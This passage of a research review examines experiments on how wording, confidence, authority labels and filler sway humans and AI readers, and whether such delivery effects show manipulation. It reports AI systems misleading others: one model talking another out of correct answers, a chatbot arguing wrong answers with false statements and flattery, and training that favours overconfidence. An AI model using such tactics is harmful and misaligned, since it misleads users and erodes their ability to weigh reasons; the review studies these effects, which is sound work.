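Lukassen and colleagues collected 2,730 judgements from two models, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, about forecasts of a household's weekly electricity use. In their placebic experiment, the models estimated how far off each forecast was and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. Every prompt included the figures behind the forecast. Some prompts also included a written explanation of that forecast or of a different week's forecast.

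| Explanation | Average confidence | Correct estimates |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.81 | 45.0% |
| For a different forecast | 3.90 | 45.8% |
| For this forecast | 3.95 | 47.9% |

The researchers conclude that the presence of text, not its content, raised confidence. The data are consistent with that conclusion but don't establish it. The real explanation raised confidence significantly (p = 0.002), while the effect of the mismatched one fell just short of significance (p = 0.051), and the difference between the two was not significant (p = 0.12). In another of their experiments, adding a real explanation to the same kinds of figures did not significantly change confidence (p = 0.62).

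The researchers found a clearer effect when they corrupted the inputs to the forecasts. The AI judges recognised these forecasts as unreliable 30% of the time without an explanation and 15% of the time with one. The explanations described the corrupted figures as though they made sense, so their content, rather than their delivery, may well have caused this drop.

### Filler and repetition

Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Rambling?*, had one AI model try to talk another out of correct answers to multiple-choice exam questions. The persuading model could write out its reasoning before its message. The researchers kept the message the same but replaced the reasoning with other text, matching its length when they used filler, random text or a repeated conclusion. The table shows how often the other model switched to the wrong answer.

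| Text added to the message | Switched to the wrong answer |
|---|---|
| None | 46.3% |
| The model's own reasoning | 65.8% |
| Meaningless filler | 62.3% |
| Random text | 61.6% |
| The conclusion, repeated | 70.9% |
| A different model's reasoning | 32.4% |

Filler worked nearly as well as real reasoning, and repeating the conclusion worked slightly better. The switching rate rose with the amount of filler, from 47.0% at 20 tokens to 67.8% at 1,000. When the total length stayed the same, stating the conclusion once among filler worked about as well as stating it ten times.

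Content still mattered, because the message was less persuasive with a different model's reasoning than with none. That reasoning may have conflicted with the message, for example by pointing to the correct answer.

This test used one pair of small models, and the model being persuaded had to reply with a single letter, so it had no room to examine the message. In the wider study, models that reasoned before answering were harder to mislead. The result is also weak evidence of how people respond to length, since a person would notice that a message was full of meaningless text.

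### Authority and assertive wording

Ni (2026), in *Position Matters More Than Channel*, tested how source labels and expressed confidence affect Qwen3.5-27B, an open-weight model. The experiment used 300 questions that the model answered with an error rate of only 0.9% on its own. Ni added a short note favouring a wrong answer, with or without a false argument, and changed only the note's supposed author or how certain it sounded.

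| Change to the note | Extra errors, note alone | Extra errors, note with a false argument |
|---|---|---|
| From an authority instead of another participant | About 10 points | About 25 points |
| Assertive instead of hedged | 16 points | 27 points |

It made little difference whether the authority was a professor or the person running the session. The hedged note also made a weaker claim, so the effect of certainty isn't due to tone alone.

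A second set of wordings gave smaller effects in the same direction, but only the effect of certainty was reliable. Adding unrelated sentences to the note reduced errors by 4 to 7 points, so the effect of filler on one small model does not hold for AI readers in general.

Models also differ greatly in how readily they defer. Ni cites a study in which a note from a supposedly verified source overturned 45% of this model's correct answers but under 1% of those from Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. Another study, of 14 models, found that confidence and an outside source had much more effect than claims of expertise, which had little.

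### Learned style and intent to mislead

A chatbot may say "definitely" in a wrong answer because it aims to mislead the reader, or only because that kind of answer scored well in training. A reader can't tell which from the wording alone.

The evidence shows that the simpler explanation is possible. Raters miss errors in assertive answers, and reward models penalise expressions of doubt, so training can favour overconfidence without anyone intending it. But Fein and colleagues did not test what chatbots learn from the reward models they studied, and the comparison between Llama 2 and Command is too loosely controlled to show how much training changes a chatbot's style. None of these studies tested for an intention to mislead.

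One possible but inconclusive test for an aim to deceive is whether a chatbot sounds more confident when the context shows that readers can't check its answers. If raters could check answers about arithmetic but not about history, training could teach a chatbot to sound surer about history without giving it that aim. A more informative test would use readers who distrust confident answers, in a setting unlike the chatbot's training. A chatbot with a learned style would probably keep sounding confident, while one that aimed to mislead would have a reason to hedge.

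## What a delivery effect shows about influence that works around reasons

Suppose a chatbot advises two groups of people to replace a washing machine and gives both the same reason, the cost of the repair. For one group it adds "I'm certain of this", and that group believes the advice more. It is tempting to conclude that the added sentence worked around people's reasons. The argument has four steps:

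1. Both groups received the same content.
2. One group believed the advice more.
3. The stated reasons therefore do not explain the difference.
4. The added sentence therefore influenced people without engaging their capacity to weigh reasons.

Random assignment and well-matched versions support step 3 well, but the step can still fail if the cue changes how closely people read. If the added sentence made people study the cost comparison, the comparison itself may have convinced them.

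Step 4 also has to assume that the stated reasons were the only ones people had. That is false if the chatbot's certainty is itself a reason. If someone knows that this chatbot is usually right when it says it is certain, she learns something relevant from the added sentence and would be unwise to ignore it.

### What bypassing requires

Philosophers disagree about what it means to bypass reason. Gorin (2014), in *Do Manipulators Always Threaten Rationality?*, starts from a strict sense, in which an influence bypasses a person's rational capacities if it does not engage them at all. These are the capacities to revise beliefs logically, compare options in light of one's beliefs and values, and act on the result. One of his examples is a device that directly controls a man's brain. Few effects of wording would count as bypassing in this sense, because a reader has to understand "I'm certain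 of this" before it can affect her. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) raises the same problem for tactics such as guilt trips and peer pressure, which seem manipulative but don't stop people from reasoning.

A looser definition covers any influence that avoids conscious deliberation. Klenk (2024), in *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation*, objects that this includes too much. For example, it covers a good mechanic's influence on a customer who simply takes their word. People often accept what a credible person tells them without thinking it over, and this is usually sensible. Rules of thumb can also be reasonable if they tend to give the right answer.

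Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), in *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, define manipulation as intentional, hidden influence that exploits a weakness in someone's decision-making. An influence is hidden if the person isn't aware of it and couldn't easily become aware of it. In their view, people who know about an influence can take it into account when they decide.

People can notice a cue without knowing that it influences them. Readers can see whether a sentence is blue or yellow, but few would guess that the colour might affect whether they believe it. A manipulation check can't establish whether people knew the cue was influencing them.

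Other philosophers define manipulation by the damage it does to reasoning. According to Robert Noggle's "Mistake Account", as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes it, manipulation works by inducing a mistake, which can be a false belief, an unwarranted emotion, too much attention to something unimportant, or a choice against the person's own better judgement. In later work, Gorin suggested that manipulation is influence that deliberately fails to track reasons.

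These last accounts are the most useful for experiments because they suggest something to measure. A cue should change how strongly people believe a claim by about as much as the cue is worth as evidence, so a cue with no bearing on whether the claim is true should not change their belief.

Most definitions of manipulation also require an intention or purpose, which an experiment on readers can't detect. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) defines manipulation as "deliberately circumventing or depreciating" a person's capacity to reason. Researchers who randomly choose which readers see a phrase can learn its effect, but not why a chatbot normally uses it.

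### How much a cue is worth as evidence

Suppose a chatbot says "I'm certain" in 80% of its right answers and 40% of its wrong ones, and a reader thinks a particular answer is as likely to be right as wrong. Out of 100 such answers, the phrase would appear in 40 of the 50 right ones and 20 of the 50 wrong ones. If she sees the phrase, she should raise her estimate that the answer is right from 50% to 67%, because 40 of the 60 answers with the phrase are right. If the phrase is missing, she should lower her estimate to 25%, because only 10 of the remaining 40 answers are right.

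The general rule is

odds after the cue = odds before × P(cue | right) / P(cue | wrong)

The last fraction is called the likelihood ratio. Here it is 0.8 / 0.4, or 2, which turns even odds into odds of two to one.

If researchers add the phrase at random, it is equally common in right and wrong answers, so its likelihood ratio is 1. A reader who knows this should stay at 50%.

Participants usually don't know that the delivery is uninformative. In Steyvers and colleagues' experiment, for example, people had little way of discovering this about the phrase "I am sure." Suppose a reader thinks the phrase is equally likely to follow the chatbot's normal pattern, appearing in 80% of right answers and 40% of wrong ones, or to have been added at random to 60% of all answers. She should then expect it in 70% of right answers and 50% of wrong ones.

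| What the reader believes about the phrase | Chance in a right answer | Chance in a wrong answer | Belief after seeing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| It follows the chatbot's normal pattern | 80% | 40% | 67% |
| Someone added it at random | 60% | 60% | 50% |
| Either is equally likely | 70% | 50% | 58% |

This reader could reasonably move to 58% because she is applying a habit that works elsewhere, even though the phrase means nothing in this experiment.

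People can also give real evidence too much weight. A reader who goes from 50% to 90% confidence that an answer is right is treating the phrase as nine times as common in right answers as in wrong ones. If it is only twice as common, she has overreacted. To detect this, researchers need to ask people for probabilities and know how often the cue appears with right and wrong answers in ordinary use.

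Reliance is a poor measure of overreaction. If everyone followed advice only when they thought it was at least 60% likely to be right, a phrase that raised their belief from 50% to 67% would raise reliance from 0% to 100%. The large gap in reliance between unsure and certain answers in the trivia experiment could therefore have come from a much smaller difference in belief.

The value of a cue also depends on what the reader already knows. A mechanic who has taken out the drum and seen the worn bearing learns nothing more about the bearing from the chatbot's confidence. A reader who can't judge the argument has more use for the cue. Dual-process theories predict that people with little knowledge will rely more on cues, and they often should.

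### Evidential, uninformative and scrutiny-reducing cues

Three kinds of cue can produce a delivery effect.

| Kind of cue | Example | How a well-informed reader should respond |
|---|---|---|
| Evidential | "I'm certain" from a chatbot that says so mostly when it is right | Believe the answer more, by as much as the cue is worth |
| Uninformative | "I'm certain", added by coin toss | Ignore it |
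| Scrutiny-reducing | A confident tone that makes an error in the explanation easier to miss | Check as carefully as the risk of error warrants |

A cue's wording alone does not show whether it gives people a reason to believe a message or influences them in some other way. "I'm certain" can be good evidence from one chatbot and no evidence from another, and it can make readers less careful in both cases. A pleasant synthetic voice is normally uninformative about washing machines. The phrase "because I have to make copies" in the copier experiment also looks uninformative, unless it was evidence that the asker had a real need.

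If people change their beliefs because of a cue they know is uninformative, they are clearly failing to track reasons. A cue that reduces scrutiny may come closer to what people mean by working around someone's reason. It can stop the reader from finding the flaw that would have changed her mind, even if it doesn't make the conclusion more attractive. The confident tone that led Park and colleagues' participants to report fewer errors may have worked this way.

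Checking confident answers less often can be reasonable, though. If a chatbot is wrong in 20% of its hesitant answers and 5% of its confident ones, checking a confident answer is only a quarter as likely to find an error, and a busy person might skip it. In Park and colleagues' experiment, tone was unrelated to errors, but the participants did not know that.

### Tests that could tell the explanations apart

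Researchers could add further conditions to a fixed-content experiment to find out how a cue works. The table gives the simplest predictions.

| Test | If people use the cue as evidence | If the cue works around their reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Tell people that a coin toss decided the cue | The effect disappears | The effect remains |
| Vary how often the cue has accompanied right answers, and tell people which answers were right | The effect follows the record, and reverses if the cue usually accompanied wrong answers | The effect stays about the same |
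| Raise the stakes | The effect remains where people can't check the content | The effect shrinks as people think harder |
| Ask people whether they want the cue to influence them | They say yes and give a relevant reason | They say no, or are surprised that it did |

The first test is the most direct, but it is more informative if the effect persists than if it disappears. If people still believe the confident answers more after being warned that the confidence was random, it is hard to see what reason they could have. If the effect disappears, they may have been using the confidence as evidence, or the warning may have helped them resist an influence they hadn't noticed. Researchers would also need to check that people believed the warning and weren't just giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted.

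Varying the record can show that an influence tracks reliability, but not that the person reasoned about it. Unkelbach's experiment, a test of this type, taught people to associate ease of reading with truth or falsehood. The training changed their judgements, but they may not have deliberated about it at all. Conditioning also responds to feedback, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists behavioural conditioning among the standard examples of bypassing reason.

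The results of raising the stakes are the hardest to interpret. In the 1981 experiment on a compulsory exam, the expert source mattered mainly to students with little at stake. Those students may not have been thinking, or they may have sensibly decided not to spend time on the arguments and so had more use for the expert's opinion.

People who are asked afterwards what influenced them may invent a respectable reason. It would be better to ask a general question beforehand, such as "Should an adviser's tone affect how far you believe a factual claim?" Researchers could then see whether tone affects people who answered no. Knowing about an influence doesn't always remove it, though. Klenk describes house buyers who know that an estate agent has baked cookies to make a house smell homely, but are still drawn to it.

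### Track records and feedback

Jones and colleagues ran four experiments that combine two of these tests. They varied an adviser's past reliability and whether people found out about it. Participants first answered 30 two-option questions, such as whether a billiard ball is smoother than the Earth would be at the same size. They then got advice on five of them. On the first four, the adviser was always right, right half the time or always wrong. On the fifth, it always argued against the participant's answer. The table shows how often people adopted the adviser's answer to the fifth question.

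| Experiment and adviser | Told the right answers? | Adviser always right before | Right half the time | Always wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: AI, conversation | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2: AI, conversation | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3: AI, conversation | Yes | 67% | | 21% |
| 3: AI, conversation | No | 38% | | 48% |
| 3: AI, one-line hint | Yes | 25% | | 6% |
| 3: AI, one-line hint | No | 19% | | 16% |
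| 4: AI, conversation | Yes | 90% | 55% | |
| 4: Human, conversation | Yes | 51% | 45% | |

Percentages can be compared only within an experiment, because the last question differed between experiments. In the first two experiments, participants had been unsure about that question. In the third, it was the one they had answered correctly with the most confidence, and the adviser always argued for the wrong answer.

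The one-line hints come closest to a fixed-content experiment. Each read "The correct answer is" followed by one of the options, and gave no reason. People who had seen earlier hints turn out right adopted the last one 25% of the time, compared with 6% for people who had seen them turn out wrong. With about 50 people per group, the 19-point gap has a standard error of about 7 points. The hints' track record was a very good reason to follow or ignore the last one, so the gap doesn't show that people were influenced by something other than reasons.

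Without feedback, the record made no significant difference to either hints or conversations. People without feedback had much less evidence about the adviser, so this doesn't show that they were careless. They did have some evidence, since when the AI disagreed with them during the first four conversations of the third experiment, they accepted 81% of its true answers and 48% of its false ones. Yet resisting false answers did not make them warier of the same adviser on the last question.

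How far should people have adjusted? Someone with no prior idea of how reliable an adviser is could use Laplace's rule of succession, a standard formula for this situation. After r right answers out of n, it puts the chance that the next one is right at

(r + 1) / (n + 2)

An adviser that has given four wrong answers out of four has a 1 in 6 chance of being right next time, so on a question with two options, an undecided person should choose the one it rejects. In the first experiment, 61% still took its advice. These people had little confidence in their own answers (21% on average), and Jones and colleagues estimated that about 40% would have switched by chance.

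But few people came to the experiment with no idea of how reliable AI is. Someone who had seen AI assistants answer 18 out of 20 questions correctly would still have seen 75% correct answers (18 out of 24) after the four mistakes, and could reasonably keep listening for a while. People may also have found the AI's arguments in the conversations convincing on their merits.

People who had the always-wrong adviser in the first experiment rated their likelihood of following its advice in real life at only 2.5 out of 7, so it seems to have influenced them in a way they would not endorse. But they gave this rating after learning whether the fifth piece of advice was right, so some may have lost confidence only at the end.

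The fourth experiment complicates the idea that people just track how often an adviser is right. A perfect record made the AI much more persuasive than a mixed record did, but it made little difference for human advisers, and the gap between the two effects was significant (p = 0.002). Participants were not told whether their adviser was a human or an AI, though 94% of those with the AI recognised it. Jones and colleagues suggest that people may expect a machine to be more consistent, or that the human advisers explained even correct answers badly. The humans made false statements in 35% of the conversations where they argued for the right answer, compared with 5% for the AI. If poor explanations are why the humans' record counted for less, people were paying attention to the content of the advice.

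Other results also suggest that people weighed what the AI said when they knew enough to do so. Across the four experiments, the AI was more successful with true answers than with false ones, by about 17 points among people who were 90% confident in their own answer and about 1 point among those who were 50% confident. True answers had no advantage when people got only bare hints, so people seem to have needed the arguments to tell true answers from false ones.

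Flattery may influence people without giving them a reason to agree, since praise is not evidence about billiard balls. When the AI flattered people in its first message, the odds that they adopted its answer were about 2.5 times as high as when it did not, after adjustment for how they had opened the conversation. But the researchers did not assign flattery at random, and the AI may have flattered people who already seemed likely to agree.

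None of these experiments varied both the wording of a message and how reliable that wording was. Researchers could do this with one-line hints that say either "I'm certain" or "I think". The "I'm certain" hints would usually be right for one group of people and usually wrong for another. If the second group learned to distrust "I'm certain", people would be treating expressed confidence as evidence. If they kept preferring those hints, the preference would need another explanation.

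### What people question in real conversations

Experiments usually ask people for a judgement after every answer, but in ordinary use people decide for themselves whether to question one. Biswas and Lin studied 489,283 exchanges from two collections of real chatbot conversations. They used a language model to label whether the user's next message accepted the answer, checked it ("What is your source?") or challenged it ("The notice says Monday"). When the chatbot had made a checkable claim or recommendation, users checked or challenged it 28.7% of the time.

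People questioned hedged answers slightly more often. After a hedged answer, the ratio of checking to accepting was 10% higher and the ratio of challenging to accepting was 4% higher. In conversations about technical problems, checking rose by 8% relative to accepting, while challenging fell by 14%. One would expect these responses if people took a hedge as a reason to ask for more support, but the differences are small.

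Users checked and challenged answers more often, relative to accepting them, when the answers included phrases that invoke research or experts. If such phrases simply made people less critical, one would expect less of both. But chatbots may cite experts mostly on disputed topics, where users have more to question. Biswas and Lin adjusted for the topic of the opening message and the length of the answer, among other things, but these adjustments can't remove all such differences. The topic, the type of request and the position in the conversation also predicted users' reactions better than the answer's features did (0.59 against 0.55, where 0.5 is guessing).

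The records also don't capture what users think or do without saying so. A user who silently looks up the answer is counted as accepting it, just like one who believes it without a thought. One person reviewed a sample of the labels and agreed with about nine in ten of those that marked a message as checking or challenging, but nobody measured how many such messages the model missed. The study is therefore better evidence about when people voice doubts than about how a cue affects their beliefs.

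### Why the absence of a delivery effect proves little about reasoning

The presence or absence of a delivery effect doesn't prove whether people weighed the reasons in a message. In the experiment on policy messages, the author label didn't change attitudes, but a label can have no effect even when the message misleads everyone who reads it.

The content of a message can exploit people's weaknesses as easily as its delivery can. Gorin imagines a doctor who does not want to give an elderly patient a scarce treatment. He tells her, truthfully, that 10% of patients don't survive it, because he knows she would insist on the treatment if he said that 90% survive. If researchers gave this sentence to every participant and varied only the doctor's tone, they might find no effect of tone and miss the manipulation. An experiment that varied only the stated author of a charity appeal could likewise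 miss that the appeal works by making people feel guilty.

False content is a more obvious problem. In the experiments by Jones and colleagues, the AI made false statements in 94% of the conversations where it argued for a wrong answer. Someone who reasoned carefully from an invented figure would have reached the wrong conclusion because she relied on that figure.

Gorin goes further and argues that people can manipulate with good reasons alone. One of his characters spends two months giving a friend sound advice and true information, solely to win enough trust for a later lie to be believed. Another, a political candidate, argues well for popular policies so that she can get elected and pursue an unpopular one. One could object that only the overall plan is manipulative and that each argument is still a good one. Either way, a test that compares two deliveries of one message would not detect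 the manipulation.

A null result can also miss influence that both versions share. If the prose is equally smooth under two labels, comparing the labels can't show how the smoothness affects readers.

Finally, opposite effects can cancel out. Suppose an AI label raises belief by 6 points among people who admire technology and lowers it by 6 among an equal number who distrust it. The average effect is zero, although the label has influenced everybody. The answers may vary more widely as a result. If the standard deviation is 10 points without the label, and people's starting views are unrelated to how they react, it would be √(10² + 6²), or about 11.7, with the label. A better way to detect opposite effects is to measure attitudes to AI beforehand and compare the label's effect in the two groups, though this takes many more participants.

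### Fixed-content experiments as a test of manipulation

The best argument for using these experiments to test for manipulation is that reading the messages isn't enough to detect it. Klenk points out that "you promised to give it to me!" can be part of a guilt trip or of an innocent conversation. We also may not be able to judge by intentions, because an AI system may have none, or none that anyone can establish. An experiment can at least measure how a particular wording affects people. If the wording still changes their beliefs after they learn that it carries no information, a company would struggle to defend it as helping them to reason.

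The experiments also matter on Klenk's own account, which focuses on why someone chose a means of influence. He argues that influence is manipulative if it aims to be effective and the method was not chosen to reveal reasons. A company might test ten wordings of the same recommendation and automatically keep whichever sells the most washing machines. On this account, the company manipulates its customers even if no employee meant to trick them. The test results would be good evidence of this, because they would show that the wording was chosen only for its sales.

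However, a delivery effect is neither necessary nor sufficient for manipulation. Gorin's doctor manipulates without any special delivery, while an honest chatbot that says "I'm not sure" when it is likely to be wrong will produce a large effect. A regulator who treated every delivery effect as manipulation would discourage chatbots from admitting uncertainty, which is one of the most useful things they can do. A delivery effect is also an average over a group, so it doesn't show which people reasoned and which did not.

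*Autonomy and online manipulation*, a reply to Susser and colleagues, argues that a person can be manipulated and still be fully autonomous, so the loss of autonomy that people fear from manipulation has to be tested separately. A change of a few points on an attitude scale, even one caused by a worthless cue, is weak evidence that people have lost control of their decisions.

The objections seem decisive against using a delivery effect by itself as a test. They are weaker against a narrower use, which is to ask whether a particular cue has more influence than it deserves. Researchers would compare the cue's effect with its worth as evidence, tell some people that the cue is random, and measure whether readers still catch errors. The philosopher Anne Barnhill recommends a similar approach to practical cases, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. She suggests that people identify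 the feature of the influence that worries them and ask whether it is a problem, instead of first agreeing on a definition of manipulation.
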